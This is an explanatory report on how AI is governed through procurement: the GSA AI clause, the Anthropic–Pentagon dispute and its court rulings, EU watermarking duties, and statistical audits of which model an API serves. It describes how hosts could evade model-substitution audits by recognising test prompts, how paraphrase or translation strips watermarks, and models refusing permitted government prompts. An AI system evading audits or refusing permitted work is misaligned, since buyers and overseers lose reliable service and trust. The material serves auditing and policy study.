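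The final text of the clause does not apply to the firm, for two reasons. The clause covers government purchases of an LLM, or of a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and a PDF is neither. It is also "self-deleting", meaning that it drops out of the contract automatically, when a contractor uses an LLM only on its internal systems. The firm would lose this second exemption if it delivered the tool to the agency or gave the agency access to it, but it has delivered only the tool's output.

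The contracting officer can still apply the clause to an internal tool by identifying the tool. Otherwise the clause doesn't require the firm to tell the agency about the model, warn it about changes or let it run tests. If the firm hires a subcontractor to write two chapters with a chatbot, the clause is no longer in the main contract, so there is no requirement to pass down to the subcontractor.

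Small changes to the facts reverse the answer. If the firm gives agency staff a login to question the model about the case files, the government has access to the tool. If the firm delivers a dashboard that summarizes new cases with an LLM, the agency has bought a product that contains an LLM. The answer is less clear if the firm uses a public chatbot on another company's servers, which may not count as an internal system. But the firm has the better argument, because the agency still isn't buying an LLM.

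The final clause therefore works best where agency staff can already see that they are using AI. It does not cover finished deliverables, where the recipient knows least. MyAssist, the in-house platform that Deloitte's team used on its Australian report, would be an internal tool in this sense.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, a contractor whose staff use AI to edit emails might have to list every tool, and GSA would receive thousands of lists it had no time to read. Ordinary confidentiality and security terms still protect the agency's files. But a firm's internal model can mishandle those files as easily as a product the government buys.

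Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote in a comment to GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA applied this principle to flow-downs, which now depend on whether a subcontractor handles government data. It didn't apply the principle to the clause as a whole, which still doesn't cover the consultant's model even though the case files go through it. GSA could have kept the exclusion and added one sentence requiring contractors to disclose when an LLM drafts a substantial part of a deliverable. Contractors could follow that rule without changing the model or getting its developer to sign anything.

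### What suppliers objected to

The contractors mainly complained that the drafts made them responsible for the conduct of third parties. Pullin and colleagues warned that some AI providers have no contract with the government and "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control. It also found the June draft's trigger, data "processed by" an LLM, unclear.

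GSA responded by narrowing its definition of subcontractor to companies that supply something in connection with the contract and also process, transmit or handle government data. The definition excludes a developer that licensed its software to the contractor and never sees the data, but it includes a company that hosts the model. BSA, a software industry group, had wanted GSA to exempt LLM service providers unless they run custom systems for the government, but the final text doesn't go that far. The contractor therefore still has to get the host of a commercial model to accept the clause. If the host refuses, the contractor has the same problem as before, though the penalty for a supplier's conduct is now less severe.

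Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download, so a contractor may never deal with the developer and have no one to sign the flow-down terms. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called flow-down to these developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). Speakers also raised the problem at GSA's July listening session, according to a summary by Alston & Bird. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

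Under the final text, a contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, presumably because outsiders can't inspect the training data for tampering. Most well-known "open" models are open-weight, so the exception helps with few of the models that contractors would want to use.

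The new definition of subcontractor may matter more. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer handles no government data and supplies nothing under the contract. That suggests the developer isn't a subcontractor and nobody has to ask it to sign, although the contractor must still meet the foreign-control rules itself. But if so, it is unclear why GSA needed an exception for fully open models, whose developers are in the same position. Formal rulemaking would be a good time to settle whether these developers are subcontractors.

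PSC also asked GSA to phase the clause in and to reduce burdens that it thought would fall disproportionately on some contractors. Small firms are the obvious example, since they have little bargaining power over an AI developer and may have no lawyer on staff. Several of GSA's changes help them, including the exclusion for internal use and the end of the four separate flow-down clauses. GSA also limited what a contractor pays toward removing a system after the government ends a contract for cause. The March version required the contractor to pay an unspecified "reasonable" cost, and the June version required the contracting officer to set a cap. The final version sets the cap at 25% of the affected order, or up to $50,000 on a $200,000 order. GSA did little to phase the clause in, making it mandatory about three weeks after issuing it.

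Another dispute was over the rules on AI bias. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles", under which the AI had to be truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". The June draft was stricter and required contractors to ensure that it was. The final text mostly drops the phrase and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what this means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, though with less scope than before.

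A flow-down clause can pass a bad rule to subcontractors as easily as a good one. A vague rule also becomes harder to follow further down the supply chain, because a subcontractor two steps away has to guess how an official it has never met will read it. A specific rule such as "Report within 72 hours" leaves much less to interpretation.

### Early access to a new model

The final clause gives the government time to compare an old model with its replacement, which the hospital with four linked AI systems lacked. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can then run the same cases through both. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that goes through these paragraphs, recommends that private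 buyers copy the idea, but adds that the window is of little use to a buyer with no tests of its own ready to run.

The contractor often doesn't decide when a model is retired. If another company retires it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava mentions that Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor whose product used that model would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving it 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day comparison if the contractor has the new version working by the end of October. If a developer gave only 30 days' notice, the agency would have about 23 days, too few for the full comparison.

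The contractor has seven days to notify the government of a change that makes a system more biased, less truthful or less safe. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be months after the change. A contractor that tests its product every week will therefore report problems more often than one that never tests. The best protection against late or missing reports is the government's right to run its own tests. That right covers the production system as the agency's staff use it, so the contractor can't substitute a demonstration on a different copy.

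A private buyer can ask for the same terms, but it may not get them. GSA represents a customer that few vendors want to lose, and it still had to settle for "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" on these points. The clause has been in force for less than two months, too short a time to tell whether vendors give agencies the access in practice.

### The White House memoranda behind the clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies how to use and buy AI. Its memoranda bind agencies, not their suppliers, so the rules reach a vendor only once an agency writes them into a contract.

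M-25-21, from April 2025, covers US agencies' own use of AI and requires safeguards such as testing and an impact assessment for uses it considers high-impact. An agency can't complete that assessment alone if an outside company built the system, so the March draft of the GSA clause required contractors to provide the necessary information on request.

M-25-22, issued at the same time, covers purchasing. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links it to the clause's ban on training models with government data, and the March draft cited it for the definition of American AI. The memorandum doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, which is similar to GSA's final exclusion. But it directs agencies to consider whether a given contract should require the contractor to disclose its AI use. An agency concerned about AI-drafted reports can therefore ask for disclosure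 without waiting for GSA, provided its contracting officer thinks to include the requirement.

M-26-04, from December 2025, tells agencies how to carry out Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order that set out the "unbiased AI principles" behind much of the trouble over the GSA drafts. The memorandum asks vendors for information about LLMs, including test results on bias and accuracy. A vendor that didn't develop the model must disclose any controls it has added to change the model's outputs, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), which advises contractors to write the same documentation requirements into their contracts with LLM developers. Contractors would be adding this flow-down clause for their own protection, and they would face the same difficulty with developers who don't negotiate.

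### Model clauses in the EU, the UK and Australia

In Europe, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI purchases in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, training data, logging and human oversight, and there is a lighter version for other systems. Public bodies that choose to use the clauses attach them to a main contract that covers price, intellectual property and liability.

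These clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the high-risk duties. A city that buys a system for ranking job applicants today can't rely on Article 16 until December 2027, but it can make the vendor promise much the same things by contract. But the clauses govern only the AI system that the supplier provides. A consultant that uses its own AI to write a report for the city isn't supplying a system, so the clauses don't cover that use, and the final GSA clause has the same gap.

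The UK government has concentrated on asking bidders about their use of AI. *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Procurement*, a Cabinet Office policy note first published in 2024 and reissued in 2025, gives departments optional sample questions, including whether the bidder used AI to prepare its bid and whether AI is part of the service it proposes to provide. The second question could reveal a consultant's use of a chatbot, and asking takes almost no effort. But the bidder answers before the work starts, so a truthful answer doesn't cover a later decision to use a chatbot, for example to fix the footnotes.

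The model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency come closest to covering the consultant, because they include terms for suppliers that use AI while delivering a service as well as for suppliers that sell AI. Broadly, the supplier must get the buyer's approval for the AI use, keep records of it and remain responsible for the quality of the work. An internal AI policy takes these conditions for granted, and the clauses make them contractual obligations. They apply only if the buyer puts them in the contract, and the buyer still has to trust the supplier's staff to ask for approval, which Deloitte's team didn't do before it used AI on the citations.

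Only the consultant has to agree to a rule like the Australian one, because it governs what the consultant does and not how another company built the model. Much of the argument over the GSA clause was about extending it to developers further along the supply chain. A buyer of finished documents can get most of what it needs, such as disclosure, checked references and saved prompts, from its direct contractor.

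### AI that nobody formally buys

All of these clauses depend on someone negotiating a contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and found that AI often reaches cities without such a negotiation.

A city usually publishes a request for proposals, compares the bids and negotiates terms with the winner. Reforms of AI purchasing mostly add steps to this process, such as a questionnaire for vendors or a standard AI clause. But a purchase below a certain price may need no competition and little review. Departments can also accept a free or donated tool, work with a university that has built its own, or receive new AI features in software the city bought years ago. In these cases, the staff who know the AI rules may not hear about the tool until people are already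 using it.

The study is small, and cities that agree to be interviewed about AI purchasing probably pay more attention to it than most. If anything, this makes the finding more worrying, since less attentive cities are unlikely to have closed these routes. The finding also fits what happened at the *Chicago Sun-Times*, where one department bought the summer guide and the newsroom never saw it.

A city could require its technology office to approve all new software, including free software. This would catch some of the tools, but it would delay every department that wants a small program. It wouldn't catch AI that a vendor adds through an update, unless the original contract requires the vendor to announce new AI features. Most older contracts don't, so the city has to reopen them or wait for renewal. With a free tool, the city has no contract to renegotiate, because the employee who signs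 up accepts the vendor's standard terms and the vendor agrees to none of the city's.

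## Whose rules apply when the vendor and the buyer disagree?

A vendor's standard terms usually include a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its AI. This policy can conflict with a customer's own rules. The best-documented conflict is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It led to two court rulings in 2026, with opposite results.

### How a vendor's rules reach its customers

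*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and having users agree to a usage policy that lists prohibited uses.

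A model's training affects everyone who uses it, including a customer's customers who have never heard of the vendor's policy. The policy binds only those who agree to it, so a vendor that sells through resellers must require them to pass it on, like a flow-down clause that starts with the seller. The Pentagon got Claude through partner platforms that had agreed to Anthropic's policy, and used a version for national security work called Claude Gov.

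| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see; can't intervene |
| Usage policy | More restrictions | Fewer; allowed offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| How Anthropic can enforce the policy | Through the contract and the safeguards | Only through the contract, without seeing how the Pentagon uses the model |

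A vendor that hosts its own model can cut off a reseller, but the reseller's law-abiding customers then lose access too. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less control than Anthropic had at the Pentagon. It can sue someone who breaks the license, but it may not know who downloaded the model, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals.

Sometimes a vendor's rules block work that the vendor doesn't want to prevent, because a limit that makes sense for the general public can be wrong for disease researchers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

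### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

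Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons in emails to the department. Anthropic didn't think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude if it wanted another vendor.

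In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

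In a four-page memorandum giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operations, and had become hostile in the press. He based the claim about an approval role on a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception.

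Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by the small outlet Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record linked the executive's question to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

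### Opposite rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled almost entirely for the company. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law before her, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

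Lin relied partly on how Claude works at the Pentagon. Once a model is running there, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, with a new draft of the contract, in which he wrote "I think we are very close here." But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

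On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

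CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It reports that the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" as skillfully controlling something, with no bad motive needed. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." To the point that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, the majority replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic trains each of them.

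Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which doesn't include openly enforcing a contract. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Training a model to refuse some requests is standard practice, so most large AI developers would seem to fit the majority's definition too. The law also requires the head of the agency to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which suggests that courts won't apply those requirements very strictly.

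The difference between the two laws explains only part of the split, because the courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any business at the Pentagon, which acted only once negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Henderson didn't reach the free speech question.

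On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

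### Who should decide what the tool may do?

The Pentagon argues, partly on democratic grounds, that a private company shouldn't be able to rule out a lawful use of its product. Elected officials, courts and voters can hold the military to account for how it uses a tool, but voters can't remove a supplier's executives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

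The other part is practical, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Even a clear restriction leaves room for argument about whether a particular mission breaks it, and asking the vendor for an exception could take longer than the mission allows. Testing helps but can't cover everything a general-purpose model might refuse. The vendor also trains the replacement, so the buyer can't be sure that next year's model will behave like this year's.

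Anthropic's case starts from its knowledge as the developer. It has seen the model fail in ways that one customer may never encounter, and Amodei told the department that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". If a company expects its product to fail at a task and sells it for that task anyway, it can reasonably expect blame for the failure, and the people harmed may have had no say in the contract.

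Anthropic also argued that declining a contract takes nothing away from the government. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth himself had said he had many other vendors. This answers the democratic argument fairly well while other vendors are willing to sell. That answer would be weaker if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because a few companies would then in effect be setting military policy.

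The vendor's knowledge is a better reason to defer to its restriction on autonomous weapons than to its restriction on surveillance. The weapons restriction rests largely on reliability, which the Pentagon could test and which may improve with each model. The surveillance restriction rests more on a view of what the law ought to forbid, where a developer has no special expertise, although the worry about collecting too much is technical. But a company doesn't need special expertise to decline a contract. The harder question is whether a buyer may go beyond ending its own purchases and stop its contractors from using the vendor.

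### GSA's ban on refusals

A week after the break with Anthropic, GSA proposed that the buyer's rules should apply. Its March draft of the AI clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the "Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". Burr & Forman read the ban on such refusals as a response to the Pentagon dispute.

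The ban would have been hard to apply, because the draft explicitly did not require anyone to retrain the model or change its weights. Suppose an agency asks a model to write a fake phishing email for staff training, and the model declines. If a separate filter blocked the request, someone could switch it off. If the refusal came from training, only more training could reliably remove it, and it's unclear whether the contractor would have been in breach. A contractor using another company's model might not even know which one caused the refusal.

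GSA also wrote that the clause would override conflicting terms from the contractor or its AI supplier. But a supplier that hasn't signed the government's contract can still enforce its own terms. A reseller could have had one contract requiring it to give the government unrestricted use of a model and another requiring it to follow the developer's usage policy. Its safest option would have been to stop offering the model.

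GSA's June draft removed both the ban and the "any lawful" license. The new license covered only the purposes set out in the contract and the features available commercially, so a refusal built into the commercial product would generally have been part of what the government bought. Pullin and colleagues still advised contractors to record each time a model declined a government-related request. They thought contractors might need evidence of the technical limits they faced, since the draft also tightened the rule against biased AI.

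### A buyer with little bargaining power

A small addiction clinic might find that its commercial chatbot refuses some questions about drug doses. If vendors set the rules, the clinic gets the standard terms and has little hope of changing them. The CDC got its refusals fixed, but the clinic can probably only write to customer support. It should test the chatbot on its own routine questions before buying, keep a record of refusals, and have another model available. Its internal AI policy should also include the vendor's restrictions, since one employee's breach could end access for the whole clinic.

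The clinic can also benefit from a vendor's rules. If it hires a consultant whose chatbot vendor requires a qualified person to check medical content, that rule already applies to the consultant's work without the clinic having to negotiate it. But the clinic usually can't enforce the vendor's policy and may not know which chatbot the consultant uses, so it is safer to put the same requirement in its contract with the consultant.

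If buyers set the rules, the clinic would gain less than the Pentagon, because a vendor can ignore the clinic's request for "all lawful uses" and lose only one small customer. A law giving every buyer the right to all lawful uses would let the clinic get answers about doses, but it would also lift the restrictions on the consultant and on companies that know far less about the risks than a clinic does. Small buyers rarely have the staff to find a model's limits themselves, so they depend more than the Pentagon does on the vendor's restrictions.

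Small buyers would gain more from predictable restrictions than from a right to override the vendor. A vendor could list its restrictions before the sale, warn customers before changing them, and let them request exceptions. Having to ask for an exception may be unacceptable during a military operation, but a clinic can usually wait two days for an answer.

A dispute between two larger organizations can also affect a small company. The Pentagon told its offices to write the ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts with defense suppliers. A 20-person parts maker that used Claude on military work would have to replace Claude, even if its own AI policy allowed it. Hegseth's first announcement also covered business unrelated to the military, but Lin found that he had no authority to extend the ban that far.

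## Can a recipient find out what produced an output?

A clinic that wants its consultant to follow a chatbot vendor's rules has to know whether the consultant used a chatbot, and which one. The clinic can ask, but it may also want to check the answer. A recipient may also want to know whether the model has changed since somebody approved it. A mark in a file can sometimes reveal AI use to someone who has only that file. Identifying the model usually takes hundreds of test questions, and detecting a change also takes records from the time of approval.

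### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike the postponed high-risk duties, it covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the outputs in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect the marks. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so it is too early to know how many do. Breaches carry the same maximum fines as breaches of the Article 25 duties on cooperation.

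Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the reviewer must at least check the facts, and a spell-check doesn't count. The text loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after the review. A team in the EU that ran a public report through a chatbot just before delivery, as Deloitte's did in Australia, could lose the exemption.

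None of this helps most clients. In one example from the guidelines, a consultant who uses AI on text advising a client about complying with the law doesn't have to label it, because nobody publishes it.

The guidelines also support the reading that the recipient of a finished document has no role under the Act. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is an organization that only receives AI-generated content. But a company is still a deployer if contractors or freelancers operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control.

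The provider's duty to mark outputs may be more useful to clients, because it applies even when the text stays private. If a consultant's chatbot complies, the text it writes should carry a mark when it leaves the chatbot. The European Commission lists several kinds of output that need no mark:

- the results of standard editing, such as corrected grammar, formatting and translations
- source code, including comments in it
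- very short outputs, such as single words and captions
- messages that pass between machines without anyone seeing them
- strictly technical material that stays inside the organizations of the provider and the deployer

A client that pays for a human translator or a company that buys software code therefore can't count on a mark to show that a machine did the work. In the Deloitte case, the shortened summary of a court case would have needed a mark, because AI summaries do, but formatted citations wouldn't have. The invented citations are harder to classify, because completing a citation creates something new, but a footnote may be too short to count.

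### How marks work, and how they get lost

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June that turns Article 50 of the AI Act into practical steps. More than 180 organizations had signed it by the time enforcement began, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code generally calls for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. It calls for both because no single technique currently meets all of the Act's requirements for content that might spread online, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

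The best-known format for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When a tool that uses the format creates an image, it stores a record in the file's metadata of what made the image and when. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the image's data, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate and recompute the hash. The hashes won't match if somebody has altered the image without updating the record, and the signature check will fail if somebody has altered the record.

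A valid signature shows who signed the record, but not that the record is true. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and converting a file to another format often removes it. A consultant who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report leaves the metadata behind without meaning to hide anything.

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and co-authors published in 2023, each word determines a random-looking split of the vocabulary into two parts, and the model favors one part when it picks the next word. Readers don't notice, but software that has the rule can count the favored words. If the two parts are equal in size and the model picks favored words 70% of the time, a 200-word passage would have about 140 of them, compared with about 100 in ordinary writing. The chance that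 ordinary writing would reach 140 is less than one in ten million.

If a person edits the passage so that half the words no longer follow the pattern, the count falls to about 120, which ordinary writing reaches about 0.3% of the time. An organization that used a cutoff of 120 on 1,000 documents written by people would wrongly flag about three. A watermarked 20-word footnote would have about 14 favored words, and about 6% of ordinary footnotes would have at least that many. So a watermark can work well on a long report but be nearly useless on its references, where the errors were in the Deloitte and Lacey cases.

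In a second 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and co-authors tested their own watermarking method against this kind of editing, using the models of the time. After people had heavily paraphrased a watermarked text, the detector still found the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly a page and a half. Translation would probably destroy this kind of watermark, because it replaces nearly all of a text's words.

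The recipient also needs the right detector. Until common standards exist, a provider may rely on its own detector, as long as it works with those of other providers. A detected mark is good evidence that AI was involved. If the detector finds nothing, a person may have written the text, somebody may have edited the AI's output, or the output may fall under an exception. A consulting firm could also have built its own system from an open-weight model, which doesn't have to come with marking built in. The firm would then usually be the system's provider, so the client would depend on the firm to mark its own work.

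### Testing which model answers an API

A company that calls a model through an API can send as many test questions as its budget and contract allow. It has reason to, because the host may save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized one, whose parameters are stored less precisely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such substitutions, and much of the later work builds on it.

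The tester needs a trusted reference, such as its own copy of an open-weight model. It sends the same prompts to the reference and to the API many times, because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. The null hypothesis, which the tester tries to disprove, is that both sources give each possible answer with the same probability.

The test measures the gap between the two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form it is:

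MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the API, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

Suppose a bank handles complaints with an open-weight model hosted by another company. The bank sends one complaint ten times to its own copy of the model and ten times to the company's API. Each time, the model either offers a refund or passes the complaint to staff.

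| | Refund | Pass to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own copy | 8 | 2 |
| API | 3 | 7 |

Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this score to compare how AI agents choose their tools. Two answers from the bank's copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the API match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An answer from the copy matches one from the API with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. So MMD² is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

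To find out whether 0.50 is large, the bank can use a permutation test, in which it pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates MMD². If the source makes no difference, the original grouping should look like any other split. Here 12,892 of the 184,756 possible splits, or about 7%, give 0.50 or more. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the bank can't conclude that the API serves a different model. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the figure would be 0.4%, and the bank could conclude that it does.

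Real answers are longer, and two long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues scored similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each from each source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that they had quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker against a mild form of quantization that stores the parameters in 16 bits.

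They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as the original differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

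### A host that tries to hide the swap

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that equality testing caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also describe how a dishonest host could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognize well-known test questions and send those to the real one. A buyer can make its test questions harder to recognize by using prompts from its own work instead of a published benchmark.

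A recipient can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could usually identify their family and developer, but not their size or whether they were quantized. Instructing other models to claim to be Llama also fooled the check.

A newer method makes the audit look more like normal use. According to *DiFR* (2025), it ranks one API answer to each prompt against a set of answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100. If the models are the same, the API's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced the method and tried it on three commercial APIs. But a buyer can't run a local copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so it can only compare a reseller's version with the developer's own API.

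In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official models with "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell. They identified 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies to specially written questions with the replies of known models. Three more differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

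These results provide little evidence about Amazon or Microsoft, because people who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. A fingerprint match also supports a model's identity without proving it. But the 187 papers show that competent people use such services, and a small software vendor could build a product on one without its customers knowing.

Stronger proof needs the host's cooperation. Some chips have a protected area that can sign a statement of which software and model they have loaded, and Cai and colleagues consider this the most promising route to proof. A host that cheats has little reason to offer it unless buyers insist. Mathematical proofs can also show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system takes several minutes per proof for a medium-sized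 model.

### Has the model changed since it was approved?

A buyer can check even a closed model for changes by comparing the API's current answers with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same as when monitoring began. A buyer probably cares more about whether the answers are the same, since a new filter or hidden instruction can alter them without changing the parameters. Either way, the buyer has to save a few hundred answers on the day it approves the model. Few approval procedures are likely to require this, and the buyer can't collect those answers later if the old version is gone.

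Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring APIs for model changes much cheaper. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Their method sends only the letter "x", asks for one token back, and uses a permutation test to compare the average log probabilities from two periods. They tried it and two alternatives on 290 slightly altered models. In the table, a score of 1 means a test separates altered models from unaltered ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

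| Test | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
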